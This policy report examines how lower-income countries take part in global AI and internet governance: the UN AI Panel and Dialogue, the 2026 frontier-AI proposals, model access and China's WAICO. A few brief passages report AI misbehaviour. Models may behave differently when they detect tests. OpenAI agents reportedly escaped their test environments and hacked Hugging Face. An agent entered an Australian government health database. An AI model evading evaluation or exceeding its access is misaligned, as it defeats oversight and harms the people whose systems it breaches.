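| Region | Lower-income countries | Upper-middle-income | High-income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Asia and Pacific | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 23 | 40 |

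The nine members from lower-income countries come from Burkina Faso, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines, Senegal and Uganda. They make up 22.5 per cent of the Panel, close to these countries' share of the signatories in New Delhi. Africa has eight of the Panel's 40 seats and the Western group has 15, whereas each has nine of the 40 seats on the IGF's advisory group. The Secretary-General had to choose people for their expertise in AI, which is concentrated in rich countries, so some imbalance was likely.

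Panel members may not take instructions from any government, so a Ugandan expert's seat gives Uganda's government no say in the report, although she may notice problems that a panel of Europeans would miss. The members elected as Co-Chairs Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy, gave the work financial and in-kind support.

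### What the Panel found about frontier models

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. A full report is due in 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded in its preliminary report that only a handful of actors have trained frontier models. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies accounted for 91 per cent. A few firms therefore make most of the decisions about safeguards and release dates.

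Those firms also control most of the evidence about safety. They design most of the tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Leading developers have started to hold back models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds, but nobody outside the companies verifies those thresholds. Some models may also detect tests and behave differently during them. The Panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which are independently assessed, and wrote that assurance about frontier AI largely depends on the developers' goodwill.

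Poorer countries have particular reasons to worry. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may miss local forms of abuse, such as a mobile-money scam in an East African language. The Panel thought national or regional safety institutes could help, and that groups of countries might have to pool data, money and computing power to develop AI at all.

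Some of the Panel's findings do not support what these countries have asked for. The South Centre wants the UN to promote open-source AI. The Panel agreed that a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, which is an advantage after the June order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But it warned that anyone can remove the safeguards from such a model, and that its developer cannot monitor or stop its use.

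Like the International AI Safety Report, the Panel's report is free to read. But an annual report will go out of date quickly, so the Panel's shorter briefs may be more useful. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (de Mooij, 2026) reports that a September brief described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A government without its own AI experts could read about the incident in an official UN source within about two months.

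### Preparing for Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations. The Co-Chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, held meetings on several continents and received about 1,600 written contributions. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, academics and rights groups, praised the Co-Chairs for asking people how to structure the Dialogue and what value it could add, but could not tell how far they would use the answers.

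In a *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered in New York on 8 April, the G77 asked for practical help. It requested an update on the travel support that the resolution had encouraged. It also asked whether there would be interpretation, how every delegation would get a chance to speak, and whether the Panel's experts would have enough time for questions. Because many of its delegations were small, it said the Co-Chairs should keep avoiding simultaneous sessions.

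Some of this worked out. The opening session had interpretation in six languages, and delegations could sign up beforehand to speak in the thematic discussions. But the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists only one hour for the presentation of the Panel's report and two hours for the governments' high-level session that followed. If every delegation had spoken in the high-level session, each would have had about 44 seconds.

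That afternoon, the session on bridging AI divides, which mattered most to the G77, ran at the same time as the one on AI's opportunities and effects. A government with one delegate in Geneva had to choose between them, as it would with overlapping sessions at ICANN's meetings. It could still submit its views in writing.

The resolution left travel support to voluntary donors and asked for their contributions to be public. No figures appear to have been published for how much they gave or how many people the money brought to Geneva. The UN streamed the meeting on its website, so officials from a small ministry could watch without paying for travel, but they could not speak through the stream.

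The Dialogue was also less open than ICANN or the IGF. Organisations needed accreditation, and nobody could attend purely as an individual, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. CADE's *Civil society groups call for more inclusive approach to global AI governance* reports that five participating civil society coalitions later complained about unequal participation and the few chances to talk directly with governments.

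Accounts of the attendance differ. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. Neither explains the difference. The higher figure may include everyone who registered, or people who were in Geneva for the two other UN technology meetings that week. Some countries may also have had participants but no official delegation. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page also counts 163 delegations, so that is the safer number for governments, and it means about 30 of the UN's 193 members sent none.

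### What governments asked for and what the Co-Chairs wrote

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of emerging convergence that the Co-Chairs named in their 18-page summary, published on 8 September. First, AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access. Second, divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine who benefits, so investment and cooperation are essential. Third, governments must consider human rights, particularly the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system. Fourth, no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

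The table compares these four areas with requests from the G77, the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) and civil society.

| Request | Who made it | Nearest wording in the areas of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Build the capacity to shape AI, not only access to it | G77, South Centre | Almost the same |
| A Global Fund on AI | G77 in April, South Centre | "Sustained investment" |
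| Technology transfer | G77; the South Centre wanted it mandatory | "Access to relevant technologies and resources" |
| A part in setting standards | G77, South Centre | "Inclusive and interoperable approaches" |
| National control of the data that trains AI | South Centre | Data as one of several divides |
| Bans on uses such as social scoring and mass biometric surveillance | Five civil society coalitions | Respect for human rights, and protection of children |

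The requests that survived no longer required anyone to give up money or control. "Sustained investment" does not specify a donor or amount. A company could claim to provide access to technology by selling subscriptions, whereas technology transfer would require it to share knowledge it might prefer to keep. The Co-Chairs recorded a wider range of views in the rest of the summary, including calls for more spending on computing power, data and skills. But the four areas are what they thought most participants could accept, and the next Co-Chairs are likely to start from there.

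The G77 had already toned down some of its own requests. In April it wanted the programme to mention the Global Fund on AI, but in its July statement it referred instead to "innovative voluntary financing options", perhaps only because the Secretary-General had used those words in a report on the subject. In its May statement it had also argued that voluntary approaches alone could not deal with systemic risks, the closest it came to a position on frontier models. It left this out in July and concentrated on development, where its members agree more easily.

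According to EJIL: Talk!, the G77's July statement also made no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay read it out for the bloc, although Uruguay's own statement called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The Co-Chairs still included human rights in their four areas, with support from the EU, Australia and civil society.

Civil society groups from the South were blunter than the governments. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* describes a joint statement in which two coalitions argued that a handful of American and Chinese corporations dominate AI and that its development has strengthened "neocolonial structures". The coalitions said these corporations hold over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. The Panel's figures are similar, with 75 per cent of the computing power of the largest AI clusters located in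 the United States and 15 per cent in China. But the summary's four areas mention divides between countries without saying who is on the richer side.

It is hard to credit the poorer countries with changing the text, even where it includes their wording. The General Assembly had already put capacity gaps, computing power and open models on the Dialogue's agenda in 2025, so the Co-Chairs would have covered the divides whatever the G77 said in Geneva. If these countries influenced the UN process, they probably did so earlier, when governments were negotiating the Compact and the resolution.

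### A $3 billion fund without known donors

In New Delhi, Guterres called for a $3 billion AI fund for developing countries to pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and what he calls inclusive ecosystems, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. He said the sum was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. It is more than seven times what backers committed to Current AI in Paris. Shared equally among the roughly 75 lower-income economies, it would come to only about $40 million each.

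Five months after his speech, in July 2026, the South Centre was still calling the fund "proposed". No government or company appears to have announced a contribution since then, and there is no sign that any money has been paid out. DR Congo, which backed the fund in September, hoped to benefit from it.

Contributions would be voluntary, as they were for the Digital Solidarity Fund. At WSIS, African governments could at least delay a summit text over funding, but the Dialogue had no joint text, so donors could praise investment in general without promising any.

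### Whether the UN is the right place

Supporters of the UN process mostly appeal to its legitimacy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, the countries that pushed for the Dialogue see the UN as the only platform where every country can take part. Any member state can attend by right, whereas the host of an AI summit decides whom to invite. The Dialogue drew 163 delegations, compared with the 89 countries that signed in New Delhi. It also has a lasting mandate and a secretariat, which the summits lack.

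The choice of Co-Chairs shows the limits of equal standing. One of the two always comes from a developing country. So far, those countries have been El Salvador, which the World Bank classes as upper-middle-income, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which it classes as high-income. Small states can lead the process, but no lower-income country has done so yet.

Opponents can answer that a forum for every country will agree on very little. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, supports the Dialogue but acknowledges that the inclusiveness that makes it legitimate also makes agreement harder, and that countries will struggle to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The four areas of convergence support this, since almost any government could have endorsed them before the Dialogue began.

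The United States is a bigger obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, de Mooij reports. The United States joined the consensus on resolution 79/325, which limits the Dialogue to discussion, but it would probably resist any attempt to give the Dialogue more authority. The two powers can also settle matters without the other 191 UN members, as they did in a narrow agreement on AI incidents, a subject in which poorer countries have a stake.

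Neither UN body can make a developer do anything. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) argues that the UN should oversee the companies that build frontier AI, but acknowledges that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in letting an international body into its laboratories. It cites nuclear history as a reason for some hope. In 1953 an international inspection agency also looked impossible, but by 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency was operating, because Washington and Moscow had each decided it was better to see what the other was doing.

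That precedent is encouraging about rivalry between governments but less so about companies, because the two governments controlled their nuclear programmes, whereas private firms build most frontier models. Poor countries had little influence on the two powers' change of mind, and a similar agreement on AI might give them inspections without any say in the design.

Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) named lack of funding, rivalry between the United States and China, and weak enforcement as the main challenges. It also warned that holding meetings in Geneva and New York could create travel, cost and visa problems for people from the Global South. Governments could fix these access problems fairly cheaply by moving some meetings or paying for travel.

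The G7, chaired by France, also discussed incident sharing in 2026 and brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Kenya may benefit more from a place in a small group that includes the United States than from a seat among 163 delegations at the UN, while Malawi has only the UN seat.

### New York in May 2027, and the review

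The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as Co-Chairs. The resolution also requires the Co-Chairs to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. The result will go to the review of the Global Digital Compact, due in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* notes that the Co-Chairs of the first Dialogue reported continuing disagreement among governments about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance.

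This would give poorer governments something they lacked in Geneva, a text that other countries want them to accept. It would also give Washington the same chance to hold up wording it disliked. The understandings would not bind anyone, but their exact wording could still matter. Kessara, the invented country, could ask for a line on warning every affected country about dangerous models. If the line survived, Kessara could quote it to developers and summit hosts, but it would be of little use if it was weakened to "strengthened cooperation on incidents".

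The New York talks will suit small governments better than Geneva did in one respect, because almost every UN member has a mission in the city and its diplomats can attend the preparatory meetings without flying. But their technical staff will still be at home. The five civil society coalitions have also asked the organisers to consult people at the IGF, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. This would let the Dialogue hear from some people who cannot get to New York, and would give the IGF the link to a decision that its AI network has wanted.

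At the review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms. Governments could use the review to fund travel from the UN's regular budget, have the Dialogue produce a negotiated outcome every year, or ask developers to give the Panel information. Funding travel depends only on money and would most help the governments that did not attend in July. Asking developers for information would do the most for rules on frontier AI, and the United States would be the most likely to oppose it. The Assembly could also let the mandates lapse, although the Panel members' terms run until early 2029.

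## The 2026 proposals to slow or control frontier AI

The rules that bind frontier developers in late 2026 come from the companies themselves and from authorities in the US federal government, California, New York, the EU and China. Between September and December, governments, companies and the UN Secretary-General proposed several new limits. Lower-income countries do not appear to have drafted any of them.

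### Who decides now

Each leading developer writes its own safety policy, which sets out how it will test a model and which dangerous abilities would make it add safeguards or hold the model back. The developer can change the policy, and it judges its own compliance. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns, Dunya News reported. The decision affected users in every country, but foreign governments had no right to a say in it.

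American law gives outsiders a small chance to influence federal rules. Federal agencies normally invite written comments on draft regulations, and a ministry in Dhaka can submit one. But the government doesn't have to invite comments on executive orders or export controls, which it used on frontier models in June.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Lower-income countries can't vote on it but may still benefit, because a developer that fixes a model to comply will probably sell the same model in, for example, Uganda. But the country benefits only where European officials worry about the same risks as Ugandans.

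China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover companies that install restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use a model through a website or an app. It would also exempt technology that developers have already made public. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, so those exemptions matter a lot to a small ministry that planned to adapt one. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance, even though no final list has taken effect.

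| Who decides | What they control | Formal way in for a lower-income government |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Tests, safeguards, release dates, access to the strongest models | None, beyond applying for access |
| US federal government | Voluntary tests before release; export controls | Comments on some draft regulations |
| California and New York | Developers' reports and incident notices | None, beyond lobbying |
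| European Union | Compulsory tests and incident reports for the most capable models | Answers to public consultations |
| China | Registration of public AI services; export licences | None in Chinese law |

### Who wrote the proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for developers to "pace the frontier", which means slowing development until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help to work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

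Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was in close contact with colleagues abroad by 16 September. The week before, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the pace of AI development. Støre said the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products. He and President Alexander Stubb of Finland published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. If those warnings prompted the text, its drafters had two weeks at most, too little time for a foreign ministry to consult its own regulators, let alone anyone outside government.

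The 22 leaders who signed at the launch represented 20 countries and the European Commission; Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Fifteen of the countries are high-income. Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye are upper-middle-income, and Kenya is the only lower-income country. One more country had joined by the next day, when Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing.

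The Call's most ambitious demand, in the text that the President of Finland published, is for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model passes an agreed threshold. The Call does not ask anyone to slow down. It also does not specify which states would have a seat in the institution. A lower-income government could gain a lot if every UN member had one, but very little if only states with their own testing institutes did.

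France followed on 9 November with the Paris Declaration. The published lists of signatories differ. On the day of the signing, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments, all from high-income countries, along with ten companies and four civil society and research organisations. The Dutch government's list has three more governments, including Sierra Leone, but no civil society groups. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements, so Sierra Leone probably signed after others had finished the text.

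The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format and to create a public store of testing tools and results. This partly revives the Bletchley plan to share test results, which later summits dropped. The published results would let a ministry with no testers of its own compare models, as long as the developers did not classify the useful parts as sensitive. The companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, also promised shutdown mechanisms. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks effective enforcement.

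Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to Prime Minister Andy Burnham's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November). Britain had already agreed with Norway to cooperate on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so some of the Call's ideas may reach the G20 through that cooperation.

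The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a more useful place to negotiate an agreement on frontier AI than a group made up only of willing signatories. But it works by consensus, so either country could remove the substance from any agreement. India is its only lower-income member state. The African Union has one seat for 55 countries, and those countries disagree, as Kenya and Nigeria did in September.

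UN Secretary-General António Guterres has made a broader proposal, asking for an AI risk management framework within a year. He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Every state could help negotiate the framework at the UN. But Guterres made the request in late November, five weeks before the end of his term, and his successor may have other priorities.

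### A limit that the laboratories would set

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time. Before passing a limit, a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

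Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next word. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. A model that always gave it one half would score 2. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum score. For example, developers could not train a model that scores below 3 on an agreed text until they had proved their safeguards.

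Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is a single number that takes little computation. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A perplexity floor would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. This can make a model much better at breaking into a network, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so its perplexity would stay above the floor even as the model became more dangerous.

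This is a proposal for an agreement among companies, which no government would need to sign, and the reply came from another company. The effect on lower-income countries could go either way. A pause at the frontier would give their banks and ministries more time to prepare and give downloadable models a chance to catch up. A limit would not affect an Indian developer until it got close to the leaders. The developer would then have to prove its safeguards by methods that OpenAI and Anthropic had designed, to judges they had helped to choose. The two companies disagree about measurement, but neither addresses who would control it.

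### What governments said in New York

France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a ministerial meeting on 23 September, the Council's first on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, de Mooij reports. Australia's prime minister disclosed the same day that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The four opening speakers at the meeting were to be Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Three run AI companies, and none comes from a lower-income country.

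ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that the company heads asked the UN to set controls on what they were building. President Trump rejected global control, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He had also dismissed worries about AI risk as a "hoax". Four of the Security Council's fifteen members in 2026 were lower-income countries: DR Congo, Liberia, Pakistan and Somalia. The meeting was only a briefing, and any of the five permanent members can veto a binding decision. DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, argued there that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or simply receive standards that others had written.

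The table draws mainly on the speeches that Jahangir and Hendrix collected from that week, plus the signatures on the Call.

| Country | Income group | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DR Congo | Low | A part in writing standards; a fund to build capacity |
| Bangladesh | Lower-middle | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
| India | Lower-middle | Each country develops its own models and decides how to use them |
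| Kenya | Lower-middle | Signed the Call for Control |
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | Against putting risk first; AI as a tool for health, schools and farming |
| Pakistan | Lower-middle | Takes calls to slow down seriously, but fears that a few will control access |
| Argentina | Upper-middle | No regulation in advance; limited liability for companies that use AI agents |
| South Africa | Upper-middle | Signed the Call; an African role in making the rules |
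| Türkiye | Upper-middle | Signed the Call; a UN convention on AI |
| Barbados | High | Every state has the chance to shape the rules |

No single text could include all these positions. Türkiye's convention would presumably bind its members, and India would want to know whether it limited the models Indian companies may train. Argentina could accept the fair procedure Barbados asked for and still vote against any rule it produced. Pakistan and Nigeria both suspect the motives behind calls for caution, but Pakistan wants human control over AI and warned about cyberattacks, while Nigeria wants to discuss other issues. The demand for an equal part in making the rules gets quoted as the view of poor countries, though Barbados, which stated it most clearly, is small but not poor.

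Nigeria's case rests on what the country would lose from delay. The IMF has estimated that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's economic output by about 4 per cent over a decade, while the World Bank has talked of a century's development in ten years. Even the smaller gain would be worth having. But both institutions attach conditions, and the World Bank's are electricity, connectivity and skills. Slowing frontier AI would not make any of these scarcer, and existing models could do much of what the vice-president described. Nigeria has a better argument if rules meant for a handful of frontier models also cover ordinary software, or if they stop developers from publishing models that Nigerians can adapt.

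Pakistan's fear of gatekeeping is harder to answer. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, welcomed the UN's dialogue and also backed a China-led initiative for AI cooperation. His fear is about who gets access. If a few governments and companies decide that a model is too dangerous for general release, they will still let some organisations use it, because it is also useful for defence. Whoever chooses those organisations decides who gets the best tools, and the states that wrote the rule already have them. Developers can reply that without such restrictions, criminals would get the tools too. Both points are true of the strongest cyber models, which developers have already started to ration.

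### Can a bank in a poor country get in?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. They are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is generally available, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

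An engineer at a savings bank in Kessara, the invented country whose digital ministry has six staff, wants to check the bank's payment software for flaws before a thief does. If she asks Fable to find a way into the system, it may well refuse, because a thief's request would look identical. She could apply for Mythos, but a savings bank isn't a cybersecurity organisation. The ministry might qualify if one of its staff runs a national team for responding to attacks. It would then need money to use the model and someone who can write a convincing application in English and understand what the model finds. Anthropic decides whether to accept, and if it refuses, Kessara's government has no treaty or law to rely on.

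Access can also disappear, as it did for two of Anthropic's models in June. An August memo from Uppsala University (2026) describes the choice this creates for states without frontier models. They can adopt foreign systems and accept that whoever controls them may restrict the service or withhold the best capabilities, or they can avoid dependence and fall behind. The memo proposes that mid-sized economies escape this choice by pooling their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models together. Kessara has little to contribute.

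A small bank without access to Mythos has cheaper options. Most of its software comes from suppliers abroad, and if a supplier with access fixes a flaw, the bank is protected from it after installing the update. The bank has to install it quickly, because attackers can use the update to find the flaw. This doesn't work for old systems that nobody maintains or for software from a local firm that also lacks access.

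Shared suppliers are another route. Where hundreds of small banks depend on one technology provider, as they did in India before the 2024 attack, one successful application by the provider could protect them all. A central bank could apply on behalf of every lender it supervises, and several small states could apply through a regional response team. Meanwhile, the bank's engineer can use Fable for the ordinary work that stops many attacks, such as reading logs or checking who still has a password. A downloadable model with its safeguards removed would not refuse her request, but thieves can use that model too.

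The case for restricting Mythos is that it gives defenders a head start, probably of some months, since the best downloadable models trail the leaders by about that long. A large American bank can find and repair its flaws in that time. But if nobody is using those months to repair Kessara's software, the restriction has only postponed the attack, and the bank that uses the software would have been no worse off with wider access. This is a reason to add regional teams and suppliers in poor countries to the access list, but not a good reason to abolish the list, since that bank would be among the first victims if everyone had Mythos tomorrow.

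### What poorer countries can bargain with

DR Congo mines about three quarters of the world's cobalt, and its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked the metal to AI infrastructure in her speech to the General Assembly. The government has used this position to raise prices and obtain promises of investment and diplomatic support. It suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October, and the price more than doubled over the year. In December 2025 it signed a minerals partnership with the United States, alongside a peace agreement with Rwanda.

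They did not win a say over AI, and it isn't obvious that they could. Cobalt goes mainly into batteries and metal alloys, and a data centre needs little of it. Chinese companies own much of the mining, so a Congolese ban aimed at American developers would hurt Chinese companies first. Battery makers can also switch to designs without cobalt if it becomes too expensive. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, made a more modest request, asking for more processing and technological development in Africa in return for his country's minerals.

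A large market gives a government more direct power over companies. India's central bank barred Mastercard from signing up new customers in July 2021 for failing to store payment data in India, and lifted the ban in June 2022 after the company complied. This can work for a smaller market too. Kenya suspended Worldcoin, Altman's project to scan people's irises, in 2023, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. But both countries were enforcing domestic rules, and neither could have told the company how to behave elsewhere. A frontier developer that disliked a Kenyan testing rule could stop selling in Kenya, which would hurt Kenya more than the developer.

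At the UN, poorer countries have enough votes to create institutions and put subjects on the agenda. They helped secure the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and in 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal on building AI capacity. Their votes have not raised money or imposed obligations on developers, because Assembly resolutions on such matters aren't binding, and the United States can ignore them with little consequence.

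Governments can also offer land and electricity. In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion package for Kenya that included training and a data centre running on geothermal power. The United Arab Emirates, which has cheap energy and billions to invest, has gone further and obtained American approval to import advanced chips. A host state could in principle ask for more than investment, such as reserved computing time for its universities or a place for its officials in safety tests. It can still refuse permits or power before the data centre opens. Its bargaining position ought to be stronger once the company has spent its money on the site, but by then many poor governments will have promised not to change the terms.

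### China's alternative

In July 2026 governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) calls it the first intergovernmental organisation on AI. WAICO will be based in Shanghai and is open to every country. Its purpose is to help the Global South develop AI and learn to govern it. Guterres attended the conference, as did the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand.

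The offer is close to what the G77 has been asking for. The statement backs open-source models, capacity-building "based on the real needs of developing countries", and equal rights for all countries. It also puts more emphasis on safety than its sponsor's rivals might expect. It calls for leading companies to develop models prudently and fit them with guardrails, and for AI to always remain under human control. It warns that frontier models could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, the systems Kessara's ministry worries about. But it does not require anyone to test a model or warn others about one, and it does not set out how WAICO's members will vote or who will pay.

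WAICO may help countries that never join it, because Western governments now have a reason to make better offers. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went to Shanghai in July and signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call in September. It's too early to know what either will bring Kazakhstan. At WSIS, African governments seem to have won new money for infrastructure because donors wanted their signatures by a deadline. The British will want signatures in 2027, and the poorer countries they most need are India and, through the African Union, a group including Kenya and Nigeria.

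The risk of relying on China became clearer in October, when Beijing drafted its export list. A ministry in Phnom Penh that builds its services on a Chinese model would be unaffected by the draft if the developer had already published the model. But if the next version needed a licence, China's commerce ministry would decide whether to grant it, and the statement from Shanghai includes no promise that WAICO's members would have a say.

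## What the cases share, and where AI differs from the internet

The table's last column gives the highest of the four levels of participation that lower-income countries reached in each case. It leaves out what Brazil and other richer developing countries won for themselves.

| Case | Cost of entry | Who could decide | Who dominated | What lower-income countries sought | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
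| WSIS | Ten trips and 73 days in session | Governments, by consensus | The United States on the internet, donors on money | A development fund; an end to American control | Influence |
| ICANN | Free to join, then weekly calls in English, sometimes for years | Policy bodies and the board | Domain companies and Western technical bodies | An equal footing for governments | Voice |
| New domain names | $185,000 in 2012 and $227,000 in 2026, before discounts | ICANN's board, subject to review by arbitrators | North American applicants | Affordable applications; protection for regional names | Influence |
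| AFRINIC | Modest membership fees | Members and their board, until the courts stepped in | Cloud Innovation, through lawsuits | Addresses, and a registry of their own | Benefit |
| IGF | Free online; a flight and a hotel in person | Nobody | People from rich countries and a core of regulars | Cheaper access and practical help | Benefit, probably |
| AI summits | An invitation, then an email to sign | The host, then each government for itself | Hosts, and ten governments on testing | Money, computing power and skills | Influence, for India |
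| UN Panel and Dialogue | A trip to Geneva, or a free stream | The General Assembly, without power over developers | Western experts on the Panel; the United States on the mandate | A global fund; technology transfer | Voice |
| 2026 proposals | Nothing to sign, but no way into the drafting | Developers and the governments that host them | American companies and European leaders | A part in writing the rules; access to models | Presence |

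AFRINIC ranks highest because African networks elected its board and got addresses from it, although the lawsuits interrupted both. The IGF makes no decisions, but discussions there probably helped Africans build exchange points and helped Kenya license community networks. At WSIS, Bangladesh got a passage on connection charges into the final text. African governments decided who runs .africa. India chose the subject of the New Delhi summit, and no other lower-income country has had that much say over a summit.

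People from lower-income countries can speak and advise at ICANN, but the 2016 handover followed conditions set by the United States, and nobody can show that it would have gone differently without their participation. The G77's words appear in the summary of the Global Dialogue, but the General Assembly had already put the same subjects on the agenda. In 2026, Kenya and Sierra Leone signed texts that others had drafted.

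Some of these placings are debatable. The IGF might belong lower, under voice, because African engineers might have built the exchange points anyway. Developing countries' votes helped create the UN bodies, so those arguably belong under influence. The AI cases are also newer, and benefits take years to appear.

### Openness and the power to decide

The two most open forums in the table have no power. Anyone can join the IGF, and every government can attend the Global Dialogue. According to the United Nations, organisations outside government had to apply by 28 May to take part in the Dialogue's 2026 discussions, and had to propose a senior representative. A small NGO may have nobody with a senior enough title.

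ICANN and AFRINIC don't fit this pattern, because both are open to newcomers and make binding decisions. Limiting who can take part doesn't create power either. Only a select group of governments signed the Call for Control, and they can't make a developer do anything.

The cases better fit the explanation that powerful parties accept openness when the result can no longer hurt them much. The United States agreed to an open IGF after making sure that it would make no decisions, and set its conditions for ICANN's handover before the public drafting began. Domain companies can welcome a consumer group from Dhaka to an ICANN working group because they already control one of the two houses that vote on the working group's proposals. The exception is .africa, where governments could refuse an applicant with money at stake because the rules had given them that power at an early stage.

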